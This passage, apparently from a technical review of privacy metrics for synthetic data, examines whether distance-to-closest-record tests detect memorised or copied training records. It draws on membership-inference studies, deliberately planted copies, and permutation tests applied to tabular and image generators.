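Another of the panel's simulations suggests that comparing whole records can hide a lot. Pilgram and colleagues used ten health datasets, each with 50,000 records and 20 attributes. From each, they drew 10,000 records to train a generator and another 10,000 as targets of a simulated attack, so about a fifth of the targets were also in the training set. The simulated adversary claimed that a target was in the training set whenever the target matched a synthetic record on a chosen set of attributes. The researchers repeated the attack for all 1,048,575 combinations of attributes in each dataset.

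They scored the attacks with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the adversary's claims that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the training-set members among the targets that the adversary finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On average, the score fell as the adversary used more attributes. The best score among combinations of a given size levelled off, then dropped sharply when all 20 attributes had to match. The pattern was consistent across the ten datasets. For one dataset, the background report also gives results for matching the targets against the real training data, where the attack became more successful with more attributes.

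The difference arises because each additional attribute is another chance for a synthetic value to differ from the real one. Suppose a generator copies a record with 20 attributes but keeps each value with 95% probability, independently of the others. The copy will match the original on five given attributes 77% of the time, but on all 20 only 36% of the time.

This is indirect evidence about DCR. The simulation required an exact match on every chosen attribute (after sorting numbers into ranges), whereas DCR also counts partial agreement, so its performance would probably decline less steeply. The simulation also measured membership and did not establish how much the generators had copied. Part of the decline may come from the F1 score itself. An adversary who claims that every target was in the training set has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.33. Matching on one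 broad attribute would score about the same, because nearly every target matches, but it would reveal almost nothing. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that comparing whole records is the most sensitive method.

Searching subsets of columns would find more partial copies, but also more coincidences. Among a million combinations, some will match by chance, so the evaluator would need to run the same search on held-out records. For privacy purposes, R1 narrows the search based on which attributes an adversary could know. Memorisation involves no adversary, so it would probably make more sense to concentrate on columns whose values are hard to guess. R2 applies more directly to memorisation, because records with high leave-one-out scores are not always unusual, and a search limited to outliers could miss memorised records.

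### What a small distance still has to show

R3 does not by itself settle whether DCR can detect memorisation. The panel rejected the inference that a record close to a training record discloses someone's identity, but whether closeness shows copying doesn't depend on anyone being identifiable.

In the second and third rounds, panellists were given an explanation with the statement that raised another objection, that stand-alone similarity metrics have no precise interpretation and add nothing to measures of membership and attribute disclosure. The claim that they add nothing is less convincing for memorisation. Membership inference can succeed on texts that a language model is very unlikely to reproduce, so a successful attack does not show that the model outputs copies, whereas a distance can. However, any distance above 0 still lacks a precise interpretation unless the evaluator can say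 what distance to expect from a generator that has copied nothing.

The panel's work on membership shows how a number can mislead without such a baseline. Pilgram and colleagues simulated a training set of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa, drawn from a population of 2,172. When the adversary chose targets from that population, 46% of the membership claims were right. When the adversary chose them from all 322,835 young people in the city, 0.3% were. Training-set members make up almost exactly these proportions of the two populations, so the adversary did no better than random guessing in either case. R4 and R5 address this kind of problem, and the same reasoning applies to counts of close matches.

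Some versions of DCR already include a baseline. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) sets a cut-off at a low percentile of the distances between real records, counts the generated records that are closer than this to a real record, and divides by the number expected. With 1,000 real records, 1,000 generated records and a cut-off at the 5th percentile, about 50 generated records should fall below the cut-off. If 150 do, the score is 3. *TabKDE* (2026) uses the usual comparison with held-out records to look for signs of memorisation.

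This kind of comparison is evidence of memorisation only if a generator that copied nothing would pass it. Whether it would pass depends on how the generator works and how the training and held-out records were collected. The distance function must also be able to detect the kind of copying being tested for, including partial copying.

The panel's three reasons are all about reading too much into a small distance, not about trusting a large one too much. Concluding that a generator has memorised nothing therefore needs a separate argument. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) cites earlier research in which privacy attacks succeeded even though distance-based metrics suggested that the data were safe. Ruling out memorisation would also require support for the assumption, mentioned earlier, that stored records appear as near-copies in the output.

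## What a passing distance test can miss

A generator that has memorised training records can still pass a distance test. A few copies may barely change the single number that summarises thousands of distances, or the sample may happen to contain no copies. A generator can also reveal what it trained on without producing a near-copy. In that case, drawing more outputs or looking more closely at the smallest distances does not help.

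### Copies lost in a summary statistic

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 generated records are exact copies of training records. The 5th percentile is the 50th smallest distance. The copies have the 20 smallest distances, all 0, so the 50th smallest is that of the 30th closest of the other 980 records. If those 980 distances are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.50, the 5th percentile is about 0.112, compared with 0.120 without the copies. The data would still pass if the 5th percentile for held-out records were 0.11.

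Other common summaries are not much more sensitive. The mean distance falls from 0.300 to 0.294. If the other 980 records are equally likely to lie nearer to training data or to held-out data, the expected share nearer to training data rises from 50% to 51%, well within the 55% limit in Templ's package. The share of identical matches would be 2%, which fails the test if fewer than 2% of held-out records match a training record. But that share would be 0 if the generator slightly changed one value in each copy.

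The number of copies needed to fail a test depends on how closely the other outputs fit the real data, and a loose fit is common. *ReMIA* reports DCR scores for generators trained on Adult, a table of US census records with 15 columns. CTGAN, which trains two neural networks against each other, scored 12.5%, and TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, scored 13.0%. A score of 50% means that generated records come as close to the training records as held-out records do. When most outputs are this far from the training data, a generator can probably produce quite a few copies before a percentile or an average reveals them.

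Ganev and De Cristofaro built two datasets that pass all three of the usual tests (DCR, the distance ratio and exact matches) but still expose real records. They used two-dimensional points, half for training and half held out.

The first dataset is an exact copy of the held-out set, so it has the same distances to the training set and passes automatically. Releasing it would seriously breach privacy, because the held-out records also describe real people. The example matters less for memorisation, since a generator cannot memorise records it never saw. If a generator did output them all, the most likely explanation would be that they had been in its training data.

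The second dataset shows a real failure to detect copying. It contains every outlier in the training set, each moved by an imperceptible amount, and the point (0, 0) repeated five times for each training record. There are no exact matches, and the repeated point accounts for most of the distances. With 1,000 training records, (0, 0) would appear 5,000 times, so up to 263 copied outliers would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The 5th percentile would then be the distance from (0, 0) to its nearest training record.

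Anyone who looked at a table made up almost entirely of zeros would see that something was wrong. But a real generator could produce a less obvious version, with many typical records and a few copied outliers. An evaluator could find those copies by examining the smallest distances one by one, and would then have to judge which close matches are coincidences.

In a separate attack, Ganev and De Cristofaro reconstructed 78% to 100% of the training outliers, mainly by exploiting the scores that the metrics returned. The result is therefore better evidence of the danger of sharing such scores than of what generators memorise.

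### Copies that the sample does not contain

A distance test can only find copies among the outputs that the evaluator has drawn. If a generator emits a certain record with probability $q$ each time, and the outputs are independent, the chance that $n$ outputs contain no copy of it is

$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}.$$

If a generator emits a particular training record once per million outputs on average, the chance that 10,000 outputs contain no copy of it is $e^{-0.01}$, or about 0.99. To have a 95% chance of seeing the record at least once, the evaluator needs about three million outputs. This follows from solving $e^{-qn}=0.05$, which gives $n\approx 3/q$, where $q$ is the probability that an output is a copy of the record and $n$ is the number of outputs.

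| How often the generator emits the record | Chance that 10,000 outputs miss it | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 3,000 |
| Once per 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| Once per 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| Once per million | 99% | 3,000,000 |

By the same formula, if 10,000 outputs contain no copies of any training record, the evaluator can be 95% confident that copies make up less than about 3 in 10,000 of the generator's output. A service that generates ten million images could still produce up to about 3,000 copies within that bound.

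A generator may also have memorised many records that it rarely emits. Suppose it emits each of 1,000 different training records once per million outputs. A sample of 10,000 outputs will then contain about 10 copies, and about 990 of the memorised records will not appear in it. Even the 10 copies would be easy to miss, because they make up only 0.1% of the sample and hardly affect the 5th percentile.

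Ganev and De Cristofaro provide some evidence of how much the size of the synthetic sample matters. They trained five generators on a reduced version of the Adult dataset and counted how many of the training outliers appeared as exact copies in the output. A single synthetic dataset contained between 8% and 17% of them, depending on the generator. When they sampled repeatedly from the same trained models, they recovered between 96% and 100%. Some of these matches may be coincidental, because a generator that has learned the patterns in a small table will eventually produce most plausible rows.

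Repeated sampling found far fewer copies when the records were larger. For the full Adult table, it recovered 44% of the outliers from one generator, 5% or less from three others and none from CTGAN. For images of handwritten digits, it recovered no outliers from any of the five generators. The generators may not have memorised the missing records, or may emit them too rarely for the attack to find, and sampling alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

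Researchers who try to extract training data use much larger samples than a typical distance test. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite earlier attacks that generated up to 175 million images or up to 20 billion tokens of text. By the formula above, 175 million images give a 95% chance of seeing a picture that the model generates once per 58 million attempts.

Whether rare copies matter depends on whether the evaluator is assessing one released dataset or a generator that will stay in use. If a hospital releases one synthetic table and then deletes the generator, copies that the generator could have produced but that are not in the table cannot reveal a patient's record. A model that stays in use may later produce copies that were not in the tested sample, because the sample is only a small part of its eventual output.

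### Leakage without a close output

Yao and colleagues tested whether synthetic data that pass distance tests can still reveal who was in the training set. They used three older types of generator. IndHist draws each column separately from the frequencies in the training data, Baynet learns a network of dependencies between columns, and CTGAN is the pair of competing neural networks described above. They trained each on samples from three tables: Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records (Bank) and the 2011 census of England and Wales (Census). This gave nine setups and more than 10,000 synthetic datasets.

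In each setup, they chose 100 outliers as targets and ran the shadow-model attack described earlier against each one. They also applied the DCR test, alone and as part of the strict test that combines all three metrics.

In seven of the nine setups, every dataset passed both tests. The other two setups both involved Baynet. On Census, 12% of the datasets failed the strict test and 1.1% failed on DCR alone. On Bank, 0.4% failed the strict test and none failed on DCR.

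The attacks nevertheless succeeded on many targets. In most setups, they achieved an AUC of at least 0.6 on a significant fraction of targets, and 0.8 on some. Passing the distance test did not indicate lower risk either. For Baynet on Census, the only setup where a sizeable number of datasets failed the test, the attack did about as well on the datasets that passed as on the full set.

Using a lower percentile didn't help either. Yao and colleagues varied the cut-off for Baynet on Adult from the 10th percentile down to 0, the minimum distance, and every dataset passed at every setting. Even the closest generated record was no closer to the training data than the closest held-out record was, so the test's failure in this setup was not due to a summary statistic obscuring a few very close records.

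The results for diffusion models were similar. Yao and colleagues trained ten models with each of two methods for tabular data, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, and generated one dataset from each model. All 20 datasets passed the DCR test. For each model, the attack then tried to tell 200 training records from 200 others. Its score was the share of training records it could identify without wrongly flagging any of the others.

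An attack that used only the generated data identified more than 5% of the training records for most models, and more than 10% for some. An attack with access to the models' internal parameters identified more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM models. The second attack uses information that the outputs may not contain, so it does not show that the outputs leak anything.

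### Two missing correlations

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the mean DCR is related to risk. For Baynet on Adult, they compared each target's AUC with the mean DCR of the datasets used to attack it. The AUC ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 and had no relation to the mean DCR.

This comparison was almost certain to find nothing, because all the generators trained on the same 1,000 records, with at most one replaced, so the mean DCR could hardly differ between targets. The result shows that a single number for a whole dataset cannot identify which people are at risk, but it does not show that the number fails to rank different generators.

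The comparison for diffusion models avoids this problem because it has one mean DCR and one attack result for each model. If a larger distance meant better protection, the two would be negatively correlated. For TabDDPM, the correlation was 0.47 for the attack that used only generated data and 0.11 for the attack that used the model's parameters. For ClavaDDPM, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.03.

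None of this supports using the mean DCR as a risk score. However, each correlation was calculated from only ten models. With so few, a measured correlation of −0.03 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.61, so a fairly strong relation remains possible.

### The "Holland-Netherlands" record

The most vulnerable record in the nine setups belonged to the only person in the Adult table whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". The attack reached an AUC of 0.94 on this record with CTGAN as the generator, although every dataset passed both tests.

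Yao and colleagues traced the leak to that one value. "Holland-Netherlands" appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when CTGAN had trained on the record, and in none when it had not. An outsider could therefore guess that the person was in the training set whenever the value appeared. This rule separates the two cases 92% of the time and ties in the other 8%, which gives an AUC of 0.92 + 0.08/2 = 0.96, slightly better than the trained attack.

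DCR barely detects this partial match because, in a table with 15 columns, a match on native country reduces the average distance by at most 1/15, or about 0.07. The generated records with the rare value were not the ones closest to the real record.

Whether CTGAN memorised this record depends on the definition. It did not reproduce the record, since it copied only one value and combined it with unrelated ones. But under the counterfactual definition, the leave-one-out score would be very high, because a generator that never outputs "Holland-Netherlands" gives the full record a probability of practically zero.

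The explanation may simply be that a table generator usually takes its list of possible countries from the training data and cannot produce any others. The generator may have retained nothing else about the person. This is still a leak, and a bad one if being in the table is itself sensitive, but it is quite different from what most people mean when they say that an image or language model has memorised something.

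Yao and colleagues point out that a test designed to find unique values would catch only this one type of leak. A membership attack can learn from examples which features of the output reveal that a record was in the training data, including combinations of values that nobody thought to check.

### How much the study says about memorisation

Yao and colleagues evaluated DCR against membership inference. They did not count how many copies or near-copies the generators produced, so their results do not show how often DCR misses reproduction. In the case they examined most closely, a large distance correctly indicated that the generator had not reproduced the record. They also grant that DCR detects the most severe violations, such as synthetic data that consist mostly of copies.

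IndHist shows the difference between inferring membership and reproducing a record. It draws every column independently, so it cannot store which values belong together in one person's record. Any success an attack has against it must come from traces such as rare values or slightly altered frequencies.

A weaker objection is that the main experiments targeted outliers, which could exaggerate the risk and went against the expert panel's advice not to preselect vulnerable records. To check, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records for Baynet on Adult. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, and every dataset again passed both tests. Chance cannot explain AUCs this high, because with 1,000 evaluation models, the AUC of an attack no better than guessing would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.02.

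In the full test, 80% of the records had an AUC below 0.6, so the risk was low for most of them. The training sets were also small, and smaller training sets tend to leak more about each record. The proportion of records at risk might therefore be lower for a generator trained on millions of records. The central finding is less likely to change, because a unique value or an unusual combination of values can expose a person in a large dataset too.

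### Other comparisons with attacks

Several other studies have compared distance metrics with attacks, with conflicting results. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered 48 datasets and nine generators and found that similarity metrics correlate only weakly with attack results. Its attacks needed only the synthetic data and, in some cases, a reference set of similar real records. Ward, Wang and colleagues did not use shadow models, which they consider less realistic because the attacker has to know how the generator works. The weak correlation therefore also appears with attacks that need less computation than those Yao and colleagues used on the older generators.

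Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*, found a closer relation between distance metrics and attack success. They trained four generators on 30 random splits of each of three tables, and averaged the AUC of four attacks. The attacks generally did better when a larger share of the generated records was closer to the training data than to the held-out data. Much of this trend seems to come from one generator, Mixup, which blends pairs of real records. The average AUC was up to 0.8 for Mixup and stayed below 0.6 for the other three generators. On the two smaller tables, the distance metrics varied widely while the AUC stayed fairly stable.

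*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* reports strong correlations between DCR and attacks that use only the synthetic data. Some of this correlation comes from the design of the attacks, several of which look for the nearest synthetic record. The same applies to Fantino and colleagues' results, because one of their four attacks uses only the distance to the nearest synthetic record.

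Differences between datasets may explain part of the disagreement. *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found no apparent relation between SDV's overfitting score and the strength of the differential privacy guarantee. The score seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the generator. If this is generally true, DCR could track leakage within one table, where only the generator or the amount of copying changes, and still be nearly useless for comparing leakage across 48 tables.

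A similar problem arises for individual records. *PRIVET* (2025) notes that a record in a crowded region will have a generated record nearby whether or not the generator trained on it. Raw distance therefore ranks records mainly by how crowded their surroundings are, and only secondarily by whether the generator trained on them. Distance can also overstate risk. *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (2026) found that some distance-based heuristics indicate a high risk where an attack with full access to the model finds none.

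*ReMIA* compares how often different methods detect a leakage risk across the same 33 combinations of three tables and 11 generators. A method counts as detecting a risk if it scored above 50% in every repetition. The shadow-model attacks covered only 21 of the combinations because they require so much computation.

| Method | Combinations in which it detected a risk |
|---|---|
| DCR | 3 of 33 |
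| Shadow-model attack on a typical record | 9 of 21 |
| DOMIAS, which compares how densely synthetic and real records cluster around the target | 22 of 33 |
| ReMIA, which tests whether two synthetic datasets reveal which of two training sets a record came from | 24 of 33 |
| Shadow-model attack on an extreme outlier | 19 of 21 |

DCR did detect a problem with Baynet on Adult, with a score of 76%, although every synthetic dataset from the same combination passed in Yao and colleagues' study. The two studies used different versions of the DCR test, but the generators evidently behaved differently too. The shadow-model attack in *ReMIA* had an AUC of 0.82 even on a typical record, whereas Yao and colleagues found an AUC below 0.6 for most records. This fits the idea that DCR detects leaks that affect most of a generator's training data and misses those that affect a minority.

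Different attacks also give inconsistent results. In *ReMIA*, the rank correlation between results for the outlier and the typical record was 0.00. A metric could hardly correlate well with both, so a weak correlation with one kind of attack is not enough to show that the metric measures nothing.

### When the copies are known to be there

The most informative experiments on memorisation are those in which researchers deliberately add the copies. *ReMIA* and *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* both mixed real training records into otherwise harmless data. Most of the researchers on the two studies work for Aindo, which sells synthetic data, though not all their findings favour DCR. In both studies, the DCR score rose steadily with the share of copied records. In *ReMIA*, it stayed close to the best score that any membership attack could achieve, which is an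 AUC of $(1+p)/2$ when a fraction $p$ of the records are copies.

*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* also overfitted a table generator built on GPT-2 until its error on new data was twice the minimum. On a table of Texas hospital records, the exact-match score was only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the DCR score rose from about 0 to 0.48. Nearly half of the generated records were within a cut-off distance of a real record, when only about 2% should have been. DCR can therefore detect widespread near-copying that a search for exact copies would miss.

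DCR did much worse when every copy was heavily altered. *ReMIA* tested an anonymisation method that adds random noise separately to each column of real records. DCR performed poorly on the resulting data, while the shadow-model attack on outliers still did well. Small changes in many columns can add up to a larger distance than the one between two unrelated but similar people, so the altered copy looks no closer to its original than an ordinary record would.

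## Comparing with held-out data: what it assumes about the model

A distance test can also wrongly fail a generator that has copied nothing. Comparing generated records with held-out ones is meant to prevent this, but it does not always work, because many generators favour typical records, which tend to lie close to real data whether or not the generator was trained on it.

### The data-copying test

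The usual pass rule for DCR compares one low percentile of two lists of distances. Meehan and colleagues compare the whole lists, using a standard rank test called the Mann-Whitney test. They need three samples: the training set $T$, a held-out set $H$ of $n$ records, and a set $G$ of $m$ generated records. The test then runs as follows:

1. Find the distance from each generated record, and from each held-out record, to the nearest training record.
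2. Rank all $m+n$ distances together, from 1 for the smallest to $m+n$ for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the generated records and subtract $m(m+1)/2$, the lowest total they could have. The result, $U$, is the number of pairs of one generated and one held-out record in which the generated record is further from the training set.
4. Convert $U$ to a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations it lies from its expected value:

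$$z=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

5. Compare $z$ with the standard normal curve, a reasonable approximation when both samples have more than 20 records.

A strongly negative score means that generated records tend to be closer to the training set than held-out records are, which Meehan and colleagues interpret as copying. They interpret a strongly positive score as underfitting, meaning that the generator has not learned the data well enough to produce realistic records.

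In the earlier example with ages, the generated records had distances of 5, 5, 15 and 0, and the held-out records had distances of 2, 3, 1 and 10. The generated record is further away in 10 of the 16 pairs, so $U=10$ and $z=(10-8)/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.58$. Four records are too few for the normal curve. At any sample size, though, the test counts how often generated records are nearer, regardless of how much nearer they are, so the exact copy of the 70-year-old counts no more than an output slightly nearer than the nearest held-out record.

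The null hypothesis is that a generated record $x$ is as likely as a held-out record $h$ to lie nearer the training set:

$$\Delta=\Pr[\mathrm{DCR}(x,T)>\mathrm{DCR}(h,T)]=\tfrac12.$$

If the generator has learned the distribution of the data perfectly, the generated and held-out records are independent draws from the same distribution, and so are their distances to the training set. Either distance is then equally likely to be the larger, with probability one half if ties are impossible. Ties are common in tables with few columns, and each tie is usually counted as half.

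The test does respond to copying. Meehan and colleagues tried it on kernel density estimates, simple generators that add noise to training records and end up copying them when the noise is reduced. On two-dimensional points, a version of the score was close to 0 at the noise level that best fitted the data and fell sharply at lower noise levels. Three of the four existing measures they tried barely changed. On handwritten digits, however, the score indicated slight overfitting even at the best-fitting noise level.

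A negative score is hard to interpret. If the generator's distribution equals the data's, then $\Delta$ is one half, so a $\Delta$ below one half shows that the distributions differ, but not why. The generator may be copying training records, or it may produce typical records too often.

Meehan and colleagues distinguish copying from over-representation, in which a generator produces too many records of some kind. In their example, the data form two equally common clusters, and the generator models only one of them, perfectly and without copying. Suppose this cluster is so tight that every record in it is nearer to its neighbours than any record in the other cluster is to its own. Half of the held-out records come from the loose cluster, and generated records are always nearer to the training set than those. The other half come from the tight cluster, and a generated record is equally likely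 to be nearer or farther than those. $\Delta$ is therefore 0.25, well below one half. Running the test separately in each region of the data would avoid this false alarm.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. For a given $\Delta$, the expected score is

$$\left(\Delta-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt{\frac{12mn}{m+n+1}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 0.45 because the generator slightly favours typical records, the score will be about −3.9 with 1,000 generated and 1,000 held-out records, and about −12 with 10,000 of each. An evaluator who treats the score as evidence of copying would become more confident with larger samples that the generator had copied its training data, even though copying isn't the cause.

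### A generator that never sees the training set

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, constructed a case in which copying is impossible. The real records are 200 training points and 200 held-out points in ten dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation (spread) of 1 in every direction. Three generators, with no access to the training set, each draw 500 points from a normal distribution with the same centre and a spread of 0.7, 1.0 or 1.3. A fourth generator, included for comparison, has the correct spread but copies a fifth of its outputs from the training set, with a little noise added.

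| Generator | Mean distance to training set, generated | Mean distance to training set, held-out | Data-copying z-score | p-value from relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | 2.14 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Spread 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | 2.14 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Spread 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | 2.14 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Spread 1.0, 20% copies | 1.80 | 2.14 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The data-copying score makes the generator with a spread of 0.7 seem to copy much more than the generator that really does copy. Its score of −9.8 means that its outputs were closer to the training set than held-out points were in about 74% of pairs, compared with about 59% for the generator that copies. The mean DCR does not distinguish the two any better, at 1.77 and 1.80 respectively.

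This happens because the concentrated generator's points are closer, on average, to all real points. The average squared distance between a generated point and a real point is $10(1+s^2)$, where $s$ is the generator's spread, whether the real point is in the training set or the held-out set. For a spread of 0.7, this is 14.9, compared with 20 between two real points. A test that measures only distances to the training set cannot show that the generated points are also closer to the held-out points.

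A spread that is too wide can instead hide copying. With a spread of 1.3, generated points were further from the training set than held-out points in about 75% of pairs. By the same arithmetic, about a third of this generator's outputs could be exact copies before the score fell to 0. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, describe a similar case in which a generator passes even though 40% of its outputs are copies.

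The usual DCR pass rule has the same weakness because it also uses held-out records only to measure how far real data lie from the training set. The generator with a spread of 0.7 would probably fail it too.

### Relabelling the real records

The p-values in the last column come from a test that treats the training and held-out records symmetrically. It starts with equally many of each and a statistic $S$ that measures how much more the outputs resemble the training records than the held-out ones. Majhi and Bagchi then do the following:

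1. Calculate $S$ with the true labels.
2. Pool the real records and randomly relabel half of them "training" and half "held-out", leaving the generated records unchanged.
3. Calculate $S$ again with the new labels.
4. Repeat the relabelling $B$ times and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of relabellings with } S \text{ at least as large as the true value}}{1+B}.$$

In the Gaussian example, $S$ was the share of generated records whose nearest real record belongs to the training set. This is Platzer and Reutterer's measure, which Majhi and Bagchi call the nearest-neighbour fraction. The real copier's p-value was 1/2,000, or 0.0005, the smallest possible with 1,999 relabellings.

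The test has a guaranteed limit on its false-positive rate when the training and held-out halves come from a random split of a single pool of records. If the generator's outputs do not depend on which half it trained on, then, given the outputs and the pool, the true labels are just one more random labelling. Apart from ties, the true value of $S$ is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ values, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This limit still holds with ties if tied values are counted as at least as extreme as the true value.

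The argument holds even if the generator doesn't match the distribution of the data, whether it is too concentrated, too spread out or simply bad. It also holds for any statistic, distance function and sample size, which is why statisticians call such a test exact. The data-copying z-score can serve as the statistic, as long as the evaluator compares it with its values on relabelled data rather than with the normal curve.

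Relabelling also accounts for how much the nearest-neighbour fraction varies by chance for the outputs at hand. The fraction's expected value is 50% even for a concentrated generator, but it can vary more than an evaluator would expect. In an extreme case, 500 outputs might all have the same nearest real record. The fraction would then be either 0% or 100%, depending only on which half that record was in, and a fixed limit such as the 55% in Templ's package would fail the generator half of the time.

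The example with ages shows that the test can miss a copied record. If $S$ is the number of exact matches with training records minus the number with held-out records, then $S$ is 1 with the true labels, because the generator copied the 70-year-old. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight real people as training records, and 35 of them include the 70-year-old. $S$ is therefore 1 in half of the labellings, which gives a p-value of 0.5 and no evidence of copying.

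More generally, if a generator copies $k$ different training records equally often and matches no held-out records, the chance that relabelling puts all $k$ in the training half is about $2^{-k}$. This is 1 in 16 for four records and 1 in 32 for five, so the generator must copy at least five different records for the result to fall below the usual 5% threshold. Copying the same record 500 times gives no stronger evidence in this test than copying it once. The test can show that a model reproduces its training data, but not that it has memorised one particular record. For single images, Majhi and Bagchi use a separate method, which they apply to the image generator Stable Diffusion.

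A small p-value shows only that the outputs depend on which records the generator trained on, which can happen without copying. A generator that learned only the average age of its training set would produce ages slightly closer to that average than to the average of the held-out people. With enough outputs and a sensitive enough statistic, the test could detect this. Whether a small p-value indicates copying therefore depends on the statistic.

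### Overfitting and reproduction in 29 image generators

Majhi and Bagchi compared several statistics on 29 small image generators. Sixteen were diffusion models, and the other 13 were variational autoencoders or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real data. All were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, or on subsets of it with as few as 50 images. Each produced 500 images for testing.

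Majhi and Bagchi counted an output as a copy if its pixel distance from some training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. Four diffusion models copied on a large scale. The one trained on 100 images made 483 copies in 500 outputs, the two trained on 200 images made 401 and 394, and the one trained on 500 images made 103. Another 24 generators made few copies or none. Of these, the 11 diffusion models, all trained on at least 1,000 images, made at most six copies each, and the autoencoders and GANs made none. Majhi and Bagchi set aside the remaining model, which had trained on 1,000 images for three times as long as the others and made 24 copies.

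They then tested each generator with two held-out sets. One contained CIFAR-10 training images that the model had not used (a random split), and the other contained CIFAR-10's standard test images. The three models trained on all 50,000 training images had none left over, so both of their comparisons used the test images.

| Statistic | Judged against | Copying models detected (of 4) | Other models flagged (of 24), random split | Other models flagged (of 24), test images |
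|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-copying z-score | Normal curve | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Nearest-neighbour fraction | Relabelling | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Data-copying z-score | Relabelling | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Overlap at all distances | Relabelling | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Overlap at near-duplicate distances | Relabelling | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Count at near-duplicate distances | Relabelling | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The near-duplicate count is the number of outputs very close to a training image minus the number very close to a held-out image, where "very close" again means within a quarter of the typical spacing. The overlap statistics count the separate places where balls drawn around generated images meet balls drawn around real ones. At small distances, this is roughly the number of different training images the generator has copied. Majhi and Bagchi recommend the small-distance version, which combines the counts for all distances up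 to the cut-off.

Every method detected the four copying models, so the methods differ mainly in their false alarms. The data-copying score did worst when judged against the normal curve, and its errors went in the same direction as in the Gaussian example. With the test images as the held-out set, four of the 11 diffusion models that did not reproduce their data scored below −5. In pixel space, these models' outputs tend to lie closer to every real image than real images lie to one another, while GAN outputs tend to lie further away. One GAN's score averaged +14.8 over random relabellings, when a suitable reference curve would have given an average close to 0.

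Relabelling removes this problem but leaves seven rejections for the nearest-neighbour fraction. With a random split, a 5% error rate would produce about one false rejection among 24 models, so most of the seven are probably not errors. The models have overfitted, in the sense that their outputs lie nearer to the training images than to equally suitable held-out ones, but they have not reproduced any training images.

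The difference was large for a GAN trained on only 50 images. For 83.6% of its outputs, the nearest real image was a training image, and the nearest-neighbour fraction test rejected the null hypothesis with a p-value of 0.011. Yet none of its 500 outputs was close enough to count as a copy, and the small-distance overlap test gave a p-value of 0.56. Majhi and Bagchi attribute the contrast with diffusion models to how the models learn. On a finite dataset, a diffusion model does best at its training task by reproducing the training images with some noise. A GAN only has to produce images that its discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones, which doesn't require matching any image pixel by pixel.

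The result for this GAN is a false alarm if the test is meant to detect reproduction, but such a strong lean towards the training images would be a useful warning to an evaluator concerned with membership leakage.

Here, counting only near-duplicate distances separates reproduction from overfitting. The nearest-neighbour fraction flagged seven models that the near-duplicate count did not, and the reverse never happened. A difference this large would arise by chance only 1.6% of the time. The more elaborate overlap statistic was no more specific than the simple count.

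The near-duplicate count's perfect record is partly due to the experiment's design. The experiment defined a copy with the same cut-off as the count, so a generator without copies had little chance of failing. It also can't show how the count would handle copies with altered colours or positions, which would be far from the originals in pixels and would also have been missing from the ground truth. The models were small, and several differed only in their random starting point.

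The results also depend on the cut-off. Majhi and Bagchi varied it from 0.15 to 0.5 of the typical spacing on six models with borderline results, and the count's classification changed for three of them. At 0.15 the count missed the copying model trained on 500 images, and at 0.5 it flagged two models that did not reproduce their data. The overlap statistic was somewhat more stable, with its classification changing for two of the six. An evaluator should therefore choose the cut-off before looking at the results.

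### How many copies it takes

Restricting the count to very small distances made it more sensitive to copying, even though it ignores most of the data. Majhi and Bagchi started with 500 outputs from a diffusion model that had been trained on 5,000 images and had made no copies. They replaced some of the outputs with slightly noisy copies of different training images, then tested the resulting set against 1,000 training images and 1,000 images the model had never seen. They repeated each condition five times.

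When ten of the outputs (2%) were copies, the near-duplicate count and the small-distance overlap both rejected the null hypothesis in every repetition, at two noise levels. With five copies, they rejected it in three to five of the five repetitions. The nearest-neighbour fraction and the data-copying score needed 50 copies (10%) to reject it in four or five of the five repetitions.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap. If nearly all the close matches are deliberate copies, the chance that relabelling puts ten different copied images in the training half is about 1 in 1,000. The other 490 outputs are not close to any image, so they don't affect the count, but they add noise to the nearest-neighbour fraction because each is about equally likely to be nearest to a training image or a held-out one. With 500 outputs, this alone gives the fraction a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage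 points. Ten copies raise the expected fraction from 50% to only 51%, too little to distinguish from chance. Fifty copies raise it to 55%, a little over two standard deviations above 50%.

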